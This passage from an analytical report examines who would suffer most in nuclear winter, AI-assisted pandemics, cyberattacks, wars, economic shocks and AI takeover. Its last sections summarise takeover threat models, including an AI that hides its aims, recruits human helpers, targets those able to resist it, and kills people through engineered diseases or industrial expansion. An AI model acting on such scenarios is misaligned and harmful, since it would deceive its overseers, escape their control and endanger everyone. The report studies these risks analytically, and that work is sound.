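| World | +13.5% | −28.1% | −77.1% |

These figures cover only the effects of soot. They leave out ruined roads, radioactive fields and other local damage, so India would be much worse off after a war with Pakistan than a 4.7% loss suggests.

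The United States would gain food in the smallest war, because diverting half of its animal feed to people would more than replace the lost harvest. Wealthier countries eat more meat, so they have more feed to divert, whereas India has little. With 150 million tonnes of soot, however, the United States would have less than 1% of its former food supply, while India would have about 35%. The richer country's advantage reverses as the disaster gets worse, so no constant odds ratio could describe it.

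Australia would do better than almost anywhere else. Without trade, wheat would supply nearly half of its calories, and in the model, wheat grows about as well or better there in a cooler climate. This result depends on the model's spring wheat, which the team also used to represent wheat sown in winter. The team expected many refugees to head for Australia and New Zealand.

Other limits apply to every country. The team did not allow for farmers switching to hardier crops, shortages of fuel and fertiliser, or deaths that would leave fewer people to feed. Their national figures also do not show differences between regions and classes. The amount of soot is uncertain too. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand, includes a nuclear war with no nuclear winter among its scenarios because researchers still disagree about the climate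 effects.

### Whether wealth, latitude or surplus food would decide who survived

Without trade, survival would depend mainly on how much food a country grew per person before the disaster and how badly the cold damaged its harvest. Wealth would matter much less because rich countries could not buy food from abroad. Countries near the equator would lose less of their harvest, but many warm countries in Africa and the Middle East rely on imported food, and the 2022 projection shows them among the most severely affected when trade stops. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* notes that two-thirds of all countries are net importers of food.

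Trade would probably shrink but not stop completely. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models what would happen if each country's exports of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans fell in proportion to its harvest. With 37 million tonnes of soot, most countries would lose 50% to 100% of these imports, mainly because the biggest exporters would have some of the worst harvests. The model leaves out prices and export bans. Bans would make the losses worse, and high prices would determine which importers got the remaining food.

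In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues asked how many people the world could feed if it adapted after a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot. With no trade and no adaptation, they estimated that 15% of people could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month, close to the 2022 team's result under similar assumptions. They then added basic measures, such as wasting less food, saving stocks for the coldest years and feeding people before animals. Finally, they added foods that need less warmth or sunlight, such as seaweed, hardier crops, sugar from converted paper mills and protein from microbes that live on natural gas.

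| | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| Basic measures | 51% | 69% |
| Basic measures and new foods | 68% | 109% |

In what Rivers and colleagues call a best-case response, the world could produce slightly more food than everyone's minimum needs, even in the worst nuclear winter they consider plausible. This response requires working banks, stable currencies and cooperative governments, and assumes that $30 million to $300 million is spent on preparation before the war. Most of the team work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, an organisation devoted to such foods, but they are open about these conditions.

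Their estimates suggest that wealth could become decisive again if the world adapted well. They warn that soaring prices could leave the global poor unable to buy food. A world that met 109% of its food needs could still have a famine if some people could not afford their share, as labourers in Bengal could not in 1943. Factories would make some of the new foods, which would favour countries that already have paper mills and chemical plants. In the simulations without trade, the new foods arrive too late to help Nigeria much, because its small stocks and late growing season would leave it short of food within six months.

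*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) considered a still more extreme case, in which all farming stops at once and can't restart. It found that at least some countries might make enough food from microbes or chemicals before their stocks ran out, though they might not have time if the disaster came when stocks were at their lowest point of the year. If the technology saved only those countries, the catastrophe would be extremely unequal.

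Islands are the clearest sign that survival might not depend on wealth. *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor* summarises Boyd and Wilson's search for island nations that could withstand a severe nuclear winter. The University of Otago, where Wilson is a professor, lists three rich countries (Australia, New Zealand and Iceland) and two poor ones (Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands) as likely to grow enough food even in an extreme nuclear winter.

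An industrial society would need more than food to keep running. New Zealand's farmers and lorry drivers depend on imported refined fuel. Estimates of the country's crop losses in different nuclear winters range from 8% to 61%. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands produce a large surplus of food but have little manufacturing. Their people might survive by returning to traditional ways of life, which would be much harder for residents of Auckland or Sydney.

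In a 2026 review, Jehn and colleagues concluded that no place would withstand every kind of global catastrophe. Australia came closest, although its alliance with the United States could make it a target in a nuclear war. They found that countries are generally more resilient if they are democratic, wealthy and relatively equal, have a large industrial base and do not depend heavily on trade. But they ranked countries by how often the literature, or their own inferences, identified them as resilient. A small group of researchers, including Boyd, who also co-wrote the review, has written many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand. Other countries, such as Uruguay, may look less promising only because few people have studied them.

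Which features protect a country also depends on the hazard. A large industrial base would help produce food after a nuclear war, but it usually relies on digital systems and long supply chains. In a long global power outage, factories could not make fertiliser or pesticide, and the farms that use the most of both would lose the most output. Smallholders who use little of either should be able to keep growing about as much food as before. Many of them are poor, but they would be less exposed to that disaster than people in rich cities, who depend on daily food deliveries.

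## AI-assisted pandemics, cyberattacks, wars and economic shocks

AI could contribute to a large disaster even if people remained in control of the AI. Terrorists could use it to create a disease, criminals could use it to shut down a power grid, armies could let it choose targets, and employers could use it to replace workers faster than those workers could find other jobs. Each of these would harm people in a familiar way, so past disasters offer some guidance on who would suffer most. AI has not yet caused deaths on anything like that scale, so the direct evidence is mostly expert opinion, plus a few early events, such as the limits that companies and governments placed on powerful models in 2026.

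### Expert opinion on who is vulnerable

Saeri and colleagues published a survey of 272 experts in June 2026. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and then assuming that they take sensible, affordable precautions.

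In the survey, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or civil rights. That is a low threshold. A million deaths is about 0.01% of the world's population, and COVID-19 killed many times that number. $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year.

By this definition, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, or 12% with precautions. These figures may well be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part.

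The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. AI users and members of the public typically scored 4 or 5. Companies that supply computing power and data scored lowest, at about 2 for most risks. Among 14 sectors of the economy, the experts rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable, and gave agriculture and hospitality low ratings.

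The survey grouped people by role, not by country or income. A banker in Zurich and a farmer in Malawi both count as members of the public, so the public's high score does not show which of them is in more danger. The sector ratings might suggest that the banker is, since rich economies have more banks and fewer farmers, though the experts rated sectors in general, not in any particular country, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

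### Six dangers for the Global South

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues describe six dangers from AI systems that outperform people at many kinds of paid work. They expected such systems within five to ten years, and they explain why existing weaknesses could make most of the dangers worse in the Global South.

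| Danger | Why the Global South might suffer more |
|---|---|
| Economic decline | Many countries rely on exporting cheap labour, which AI could replace |
| Deadlier armed conflict | Wars are more common there, and foreign powers supply weapons |
| Lasting dictatorship | Courts, regulators and civil society are often too weak to restrain surveillance |
| Manipulation | People tend to trust AI more and have had less schooling |
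| Cultural subordination | Developers train AI mostly on Western material and judgments |
| Mass death from AI with harmful goals | No separate reason given |

The arguments about trade and war are the best supported, because they start from well-documented weaknesses. The argument about manipulation is less convincing. It relies on surveys in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did, and on studies that link less education with belief in false information. But people in rich countries may use AI more, which would expose them to more manipulation. On mass death, Abungu and colleagues say it would be particularly unjust for people in the Global South to die because of a technology that richer countries built and mainly profited from. This point about fairness gives no reason to expect a higher death rate in the South. They do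 not estimate how likely any of the six dangers is.

Abungu and colleagues also doubt that governments in the Global South could do much on their own. Users can get around a national block on an AI service, and the data centres that run it are often abroad. In December 2024 the team knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. They want these countries to form coalitions and pressure AI companies and Western governments while the technology is still developing.

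This weakness is a problem for a common argument about releasing powerful AI, which is that dangerous systems will spread eventually, so governments should make their societies more resilient, for example by training security specialists and preparing hospitals for emergencies. A country that had done this might reasonably accept the release of a risky model. But the model could reach the rest of the world within hours, including countries without such specialists or prepared hospitals.

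Poor countries can copy some defences cheaply, as airports around the world copied new security procedures after the attacks of September 2001. They can also buy protection from foreign companies, though they then depend on the seller. A country with few computers may also have few people able to misuse AI, which partly offsets its weak defences. Even so, resilience in the United States is not a substitute for resilience in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

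### Pandemics

Abungu and colleagues warn that future AI could help people make biological weapons even if they lack the expertise. Once a disease released as a weapon was spreading, its origin would make little difference to who could stay at home or find a hospital bed. The 1918 influenza and COVID-19 pandemics are therefore the closest historical cases.

The first victims could be almost anyone. An attacker might target a rich capital, and COVID-19 reached Sweden's upper middle class first. The burden would probably then shift to people who cannot work from home or who live in crowded households, and to countries with weak health systems. Death rates would still differ between countries even if no effective medicine existed, as they did in the 1918 influenza pandemic.

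The gap in death rates between rich and developing countries would depend heavily on which age groups the disease killed. Having young populations helped developing countries during COVID-19, but that protection would disappear if a disease were as dangerous at 20 as at 80. Levin and colleagues estimated that people infected with COVID-19 in developing countries were twice as likely to die as infected people of the same age in rich ones. With the same disadvantage and similar infection rates, developing countries would have about twice the death rate of rich ones. A disease that was worst for young adults, as in 1918, would widen the gap further. An artificial disease might follow neither pattern, so comparisons with past pandemics could be badly wrong.

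AI could also speed up the design of vaccines and drugs. Whether that would narrow the gap in deaths between rich and poor countries depends on what delays protection. Suppose a disease kills one in every 10,000 unprotected people each month in both a rich country and a poor one. Scientists need 11 months to develop a vaccine. The rich country then takes 3 months to protect its people, and the poor country takes 15, partly because it has to wait for doses.

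| | Deaths per 10,000, rich country | Deaths per 10,000, poor country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development takes 11 months | 14 | 26 | 1.9 |
| AI cuts development to 3 months | 6 | 18 | 3.0 |
| AI cuts development to 3 months, and the poor country needs only 6 months for delivery | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |

Faster development saves eight lives per 10,000 people in both countries. The difference between their death rates stays at 12 per 10,000, but the ratio rises from 1.9 to 3.0. The ratio falls only when the poor country also receives its doses sooner. Real epidemics come in waves, so a few months could matter much more or much less than in this example.

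AI-aided design would not remove the obstacles that delayed COVID-19 vaccines in poor countries, such as export bans and a lack of money for delivery. AI would do more to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries if it identified an old, cheap drug that worked, or designed a vaccine that many factories could make and that needed no refrigeration. Otherwise, it would probably save many lives in poor countries without preventing a repeat of the inequality of 2021.

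### Cyberattacks

None of the four historical cases involved computers, so the nearest precedents for the attack itself are two outbreaks of harmful software in 2017, which Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes. One disrupted hospitals across England and affected more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide until a researcher found a way to switch it off. The other, which investigators traced to a Russian-backed group, caused chaos for companies and governments a few weeks later. Neither killed people on the scale of the disasters above, and experts disagree about how much worse AI will make such attacks.

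Rich economies have more to lose in the first hours of a cyberattack because they depend more on software. Roughly a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are still offline, according to the United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026). But essential services in poorer countries can also rely on computers. In June 2024, an attack on South Africa's public laboratory service locked staff out of patient records and forced hospitals to cancel operations, allAfrica (2026) reports.

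Poorer countries also tend to have weaker defences. The World Bank found weak cybersecurity in 77% of the developing economies whose financial sectors face the highest risks, compared with 12% of high-income countries, according to The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026). The 77% figure excludes other developing economies, so the comparison exaggerates the gap if weak cybersecurity is less common in those countries.

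allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) cites a report by the police organisation INTERPOL, which drew on information from 36 African countries. AI played a part in 55% of the cybercrimes they reported, and reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million. Some of that increase may come from better reporting.

Dependence and slow recovery can offset each other:

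Days of output lost = share of the economy that stops × days until it recovers

If an attack stops 60% of a rich country's economy for 5 days, the country loses the equivalent of 3 days' output. A poor country loses 4 days' output if an attack stops 20% of its economy for 20 days. The poor country loses a third as large a share of its output each day, so its total loss is larger relative to its economy whenever recovery takes more than three times as long.

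Lost output is a poor guide to deaths, which would depend more on whether people could still get hospital care, water and food. If electronic payments failed for weeks, people in cities might be unable to buy food even when shops were full, as happened to labourers in Bengal for a different reason. Families who grew their own food would be safer, even if they were very poor. So the people in most danger might be those in the large cities of poorer countries, who rely on modern systems but have fewer engineers to repair them.

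### Early access to AI that finds software flaws

The main way to prevent a cyberattack is to fix a software flaw before an attacker finds it. Defenders have less and less time to do this. According to figures cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the average time between the discovery of a flaw and the first confirmed attack that used it fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and about 20 hours in 2026.

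In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it initially gave access to about 50 selected organisations so that they could repair their own software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among them.

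Chatham House describes the 12 main partners as mostly American technology companies and banks. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute also had access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported in April that British financial institutions were next in line for access.

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Bridge Chronicle's *India Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model, Amid Rising Cybersecurity Demand* lists 14 countries in the new group: India, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and eight in western Europe.

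India is the only country on that list that isn't high-income, and the list includes no African or Latin American countries. Fewer than ten Indian organisations had access, according to Metro Vaartha. Even so, Outlook Business's *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* called India's inclusion significant because India belongs to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries.

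CPO Magazine reports that NATO, Samsung and South Korea's internet security agency have confirmed they are among the new partners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency was about to join too.

OpenAI, a rival American company, limited access to its own model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it offered to the European Commission and to security specialists it had vetted. On 3 June Chatham House wrote that "the rest of the world is excluded" from such capabilities. This was slightly too strong, because India had been admitted the day before, but it was true of most poor countries.

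On 12 June the American government barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government apparently feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, and calls the order a misunderstanding. Anthropic's other models remained available, so foreign partners in Glasswing presumably kept access to the older Mythos Preview.

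American organisations regained access first. In late June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

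As with vaccines in 2021, organisations in the producing country and its rich allies got the countermeasure first. A government then ordered a stop to exports on national grounds, as India had done. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the order showed that depending on American AI is dangerous, because the United States could withhold it at will. But the interruption was much shorter than India's, and nobody has linked any deaths to it.

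There was also a better reason to restrict Mythos than to hoard vaccines, because a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Protection can also spread much more easily. A dose of vaccine mainly protects the person who receives it, but a company that fixes an operating system can send the fix to every user. Anthropic says many of its new partners maintain software that other organisations and governments rely on. They include SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, so a bank in Zambia could benefit without having access to Mythos.

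The bank would still have to install the repair. Anthropic says the hardest part is now checking, reporting and fixing the flaws that AI finds, which takes skilled people. A published repair can also alert attackers to the flaw, so an organisation that installs it late may be in more danger than before the repair was published. Software written for one country's hospitals or tax office may have no large foreign supplier to maintain it.

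According to FinDev Gateway (2026), a website about financial services for poor people, the International Monetary Fund has often found that developing economies have inadequate cybersecurity rules for finance. FinDev Gateway expects AI models like Mythos to put these countries further behind. Their ability to use protection against cyberattacks may then matter more than its supply, as with vaccines in late 2022.

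Early access would protect people only for a time. Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It had given roughly 200 organisations access by June 2026, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and specialists would need the most advanced tools.

### Wars

A few technically advanced states develop most AI weapons, and people in poorer places may bear much of the harm, as they did with nuclear testing in the Pacific. Armed conflict is most common in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, and civilians in places already at war would probably suffer first. Abungu and colleagues cite more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in Africa in 2017 alone.

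AI could make such wars more frequent. A government that sends machines loses fewer soldiers, so it risks less opposition at home. Small groups could carry out attacks that once required many trained fighters. If both sides automate the decision to return fire, one mistake could start a rapid exchange that kills many civilians before anyone stops it.

Researchers disagree about how quickly these weapons would reach poorer countries. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a 2023 chapter on military AI, thought the need for expertise and computing power could slow their spread. Abungu and colleagues reply that foreign powers often arm the sides in a civil war. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, have been accused of supplying drones and other weapons to the factions in Sudan. Fighters can also smuggle weapons or adapt commercial drones, and prices tend to fall.

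The comparison with the Pacific is far from exact. The American commanders were not trying to kill the islanders, and the islanders had no nuclear weapons, whereas both sides in a future civil war might have AI weapons. AI also would not be used only in poor countries' wars. Russia has used drones in Ukraine, a large European country with a modern army.

Maas and colleagues doubted that swarms of autonomous weapons would soon cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions. They thought such swarms could not compete with existing weapons of mass destruction because the swarms would cost too much and take too long to produce. That judgment is three years old and would change if the weapons became much cheaper.

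They were more worried about nuclear weapons, and described six ways AI could make a nuclear war more likely. The AI could be part of the systems that control nuclear weapons, operate around those systems, or be used to attack them. For example, a warning system could mistake a harmless signal for a missile, or a cyberattack could leave a government unsure whether it could still retaliate.

No historical case is a good guide to who would die in such a war. Nuclear-armed states and their allies would be the most likely targets, so many of the first victims would live in rich countries. Famine would then kill people in countries that had taken no part, although in the largest war that researchers have modelled, the United States would lose more of its food than India. The governments that tested nuclear bombs in the Pacific put other people in far greater danger than most of their own citizens.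 In a large nuclear war, the citizens of the countries that used the weapons might be among the worst affected, but most of the world's people would have had no say in the decision, like the Marshallese.

### Economic shocks

The Bengal famine is the closest case to an economic disaster caused by AI, because AI could also reduce how much food a person's work will buy. Suppose a call-centre worker in Manila loses half her income to AI. If food prices stay the same, she can buy half as much food as before. If AI also makes food 10% cheaper, she can buy about 56% as much (0.5 ÷ 0.9). The drivers and cooks who depend on her spending would lose income too, as sellers of fish and milk did in Bengal. A family that grew its own food would be less affected.

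Many poor countries have tried to grow richer by offering cheap labour. According to United Nations University, automation lets companies produce goods near their customers instead of in countries such as Bangladesh and Vietnam. AI can also do computer support and telephone sales, which many companies moved abroad to save on wages. If companies bring this work home and automate it, the exporting country loses both the jobs and the foreign currency that pays for its imports. Abungu and colleagues expect better robots to threaten manual jobs in the same way.

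Workers in rich countries may feel the effects first. According to a 2024 IMF staff paper cited by Abungu and colleagues, AI will initially affect skilled mental work, which makes up a larger share of jobs in rich countries. UNDP reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 5% in recent years. In one sample, 4.7% of women had highly exposed jobs, compared with 2.4% of men.

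But rich countries are better prepared to benefit. In UNDP's comparison, they score much higher on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index. Six economies in Asia and the Pacific have more than 3,000 newly funded AI companies between them, while fewer than one in five of the region's rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. UNDP fears a repeat of the nineteenth century, when industrial countries pulled far ahead of the rest of the world, though incomes had at first differed little between regions.

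The index and the other figures measure how ready countries are for AI, so they do not show how much income any country will lose. The gap between rich and poor countries could also widen without poor countries becoming poorer. If AI helped a rich economy grow by 4% a year for 30 years while a poor one grew by 2%, the rich economy would become 3.2 times as large and the poor one 1.8 times, and the ratio between them would rise by 79%. An economic disaster would require a large fall in income that a country could not make up in time.

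Such a fall would probably take years, whereas the price of rice in Bengal rose fivefold in about 20 months. The world would also be producing more, so it would have more wealth to share. But few poor governments could afford emergency payments like those the United States made during COVID-19.

AI could also weaken public finances. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that governments get much of their revenue from taxes on work, and that multinational AI companies can record their profits in countries with low taxes. They propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. At a rate of 10%, a company would pay 10 cents on every dollar of tokens sold for final use. The money would go to the country where people use the AI, even if the computers were elsewhere.

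Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that companies could pass the cost on to customers and that the countries with the leading AI companies might block the tax. The tax would also miss some of the worst losses. If an American bank replaced its call centre in Manila with AI that answered customers in the United States, the American government would collect any tax, and the Philippines would lose the jobs without receiving anything.

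## Loss of control: would a disaster that could kill everyone be equal?

In a pandemic, a cyberattack or a war, some people would be better protected than others, even if AI had made the danger worse. Many people who worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them, think that kind of disaster would be different. If such systems could outmanoeuvre every government and army, a rich country's borders and hospitals would not protect its citizens.

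The best-known statement of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. They write, and mean literally, that if any group uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

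They expect a superintelligence to develop goals that put it in conflict with people, but they do not think it would have to hate people to kill them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he also argued that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, so the first might remove them before they did.

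If they are right, the usual sources of unequal death would stop mattering. If AI-run industry boiled the oceans, the effects would reach everyone, good health and savings would make little difference, and nobody would have a countermeasure. Some people would still have more say than others in whether to build the system.

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaders who expected to die along with their own children would keep to a treaty against superintelligence and help enforce it. If nothing protected anyone, no government could put its own citizens first, as rich governments did with vaccines in 2021. But the argument will not persuade a leader who thinks his country could control the AI, because he would expect a great advantage from building it.

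An AI might also take power from everyone without killing them. Everyone would then have equally little control, but a president would lose far more of it than a farmer in Malawi, who has almost no say over AI now.

### How many people a takeover would kill

Surveys of experts often don't clearly separate extinction from other terrible outcomes. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 37.8% to 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would have consequences as serious as human extinction, a description that could also cover outcomes that some people survive.

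Killing everyone would be difficult. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, says his team looked for ways an AI could do it and concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of engineered diseases could come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred million tonnes of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if the AI could produce them without being stopped.

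The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in permanent control would have no deadline. It could kill the survivors of its first attack later, or make some of them kill the others. Vermeer's team had partly allowed for this by listing the ability to operate without human support as something an AI would need to cause extinction. So the disagreement is mostly about how likely an AI is to have both that ability and a reason to use it.

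Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, assumes that a takeover has succeeded and asks how many people would die. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25% and the expected death toll at about 50% of the people then alive. The expected toll is the average over all the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. He considers three causes of death:

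| Cause | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run industry expands across the planet | 15% | 30% |
| The AI wants to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | Not given |
| Killing helps the AI to seize or keep power | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% |

The figures for seizing power apply only if industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. Greenblatt calls the notes "low-effort" and the topic very speculative, so the numbers are rough guesses.

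Greenblatt is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares because he thinks an AI would give up very little by sparing people. It would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept that loss. Greenblatt also thinks an AI might spare people because some other civilisation would reward it for doing so, which is even harder to assess.

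A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that a billionth of those resources could still be an entire galaxy, and that an AI with a slight preference for living humans might prefer the galaxy. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares object instead that an AI could care about people in the wrong way, for example by keeping a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself. In the later discussion, Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic and put the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, or do something as bad to them, at about 35%.

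In his original estimates, there is a 75% chance that some people survive, and about 35% of people die on average in those cases. Those deaths add 26 percentage points to the expected toll (0.75 × 35%), compared with 25 points from extinction. About half of the expected deaths would therefore happen in a world with survivors, where some groups could die at much higher rates than others.

John Clark Levin, writing on the discussion site LessWrong in 2026, thinks partial destruction is unlikely. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny captive remnant. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die. He seems to get this figure by leaving out the outcomes in which less than 1% die and assuming that half of people die in the 1% to 99% range.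 On that basis, about an eighth of the expected deaths would happen in that range.

Levin expects people to fight back once they see an AI destroying their habitat, and either to defeat it early or to give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Among those that do kill someone, about half kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

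Natural disasters do not follow that pattern. The 1918 influenza killed about a fifth of Western Samoa's people, and the Black Death killed perhaps 30% to 50% of London's. Even deliberate extermination has usually left survivors. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about two-thirds of Europe's Jews before Allied armies stopped them, but no outside army could stop an AI that had already defeated everyone. History shows that partial destruction is common when a hazard has no aim or when somebody stronger can intervene. We cannot use it to judge which of the two forecasts is closer for an AI that has an aim and faces nobody stronger.

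### What might decide who survived

An AI without enough robots would need people to run its power stations, mines and factories. Vermeer's team thought it would have to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help it, and Greenblatt suggests it might limit the killing to keep human allies for a time. The closest historical case is Calcutta in 1943, where officials fed war workers because they needed them. Unlike Calcutta's officials, an AI could eventually replace its workers with machines, so being useful might only delay a person's death.

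Greenblatt's critics add that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI would not. He answers that states funded by minerals need few of their citizens, and that a bloodless coup is still often the best strategy. Another commenter attributes this restraint to fear of sanctions, which would not deter an AI that did not need to trade.

An AI might first attack the people most able to stop it. Those who could launch missiles, sabotage its computers or build a rival are mostly politicians, officers and engineers in a few powerful countries. Power would then put people in danger, whereas it protected them in Bengal and in the competition for vaccines. None of the report's four cases followed this pattern, but conquerors have often killed the people most able to resist them. In 1940, for example, the Soviet secret police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them officers, officials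 and professionals.

An AI could not always target people so precisely. One of Greenblatt's critics expects an AI to release an engineered virus, which would spread from the powerful to everyone else. People living in crowded homes or relying on weak hospitals would then again be more likely to die, unless the virus killed almost everyone it infected.

Remote communities would pose little threat to an AI, and *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* reports that forecasters often expect some of them to survive a nuclear or biological attack. American Samoa is a precedent, since distance and a strict quarantine kept out the 1918 influenza. But unlike a virus, an AI could search for islands it had missed, and industrial expansion could ruin the climate even for people it never noticed. Remoteness did not protect Bikini either, since the United States chose the atoll for nuclear tests partly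 because it was far from America.

Dependence on supply chains has a clearer precedent. If AI systems ran freight, payments and power grids, and stopped running them for people's benefit, city residents would go hungry before families who grew their own food. In the Bengal famine of 1943, sharecroppers similarly fared better than labourers. Levin points out that hospitals and factories keep deaths down until they fail, after which deaths can rise more than tenfold. Rich countries rely on such systems most, so their citizens could lose the most protection. Ships from elsewhere could have relieved Bengal, but a worldwide failure would leave nobody to send them.

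In no past disaster did the hazard itself decide how many people to keep alive. Greenblatt imagines an AI that boils the oceans but maintains a shelter for humans. We have no grounds for predicting whom it would admit, or whether wealth would affect its choice. Some rich people hope to arrange their own escape. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) quotes Elon Musk's suggestion that a colony on Mars could be a "bolt-hole" if AI turned on humanity. Such a colony would depend on supplies from Earth for a long time, and a hostile superintelligence might be able to reach it.

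### Equal deaths and unequal responsibility

If everyone died, the loss would still be unequal, because an 18-year-old would lose more years of life than an 80-year-old. Half the people in sub-Saharan Africa are 18 or younger, so the average person there would probably lose more years than the average European, even though life expectancy there is lower.

People also differ in whether they chose the risk and what they hope to gain from it. According to *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, and their companies are still building it. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres quotes a 2015 interview in which Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, said AI would probably end the world, but that people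 would build great companies before then.

Suppose a company takes a 5% risk of killing everyone. If all goes well, its founder gains $10 billion and a farmer in Malawi gets better weather forecasts. Both have the same 5% chance of dying, but the founder chose the risk and would receive almost all the reward. If AI instead helped to develop a malaria vaccine that saved the farmer's children, the farmer could gain more than the founder, but would still have had no say in the decision. The officials who chose Bikini for nuclear tests also risked the lives of people who could not vote them out, though they faced far less danger themselves than AI developers would.

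Some moral theories treat that lack of consent as the main wrong. Torres describes one of these, contractualism, which roughly holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns concludes that under this theory, human extinction would not be wrong if it did no involuntary harm to people now alive, for example if everyone freely decided not to have children. An AI that killed everyone would do such harm. The developers' own deaths would not make it less wrong to have gambled with everyone else's lives.

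### Whether extinction distracts from harm to the poor

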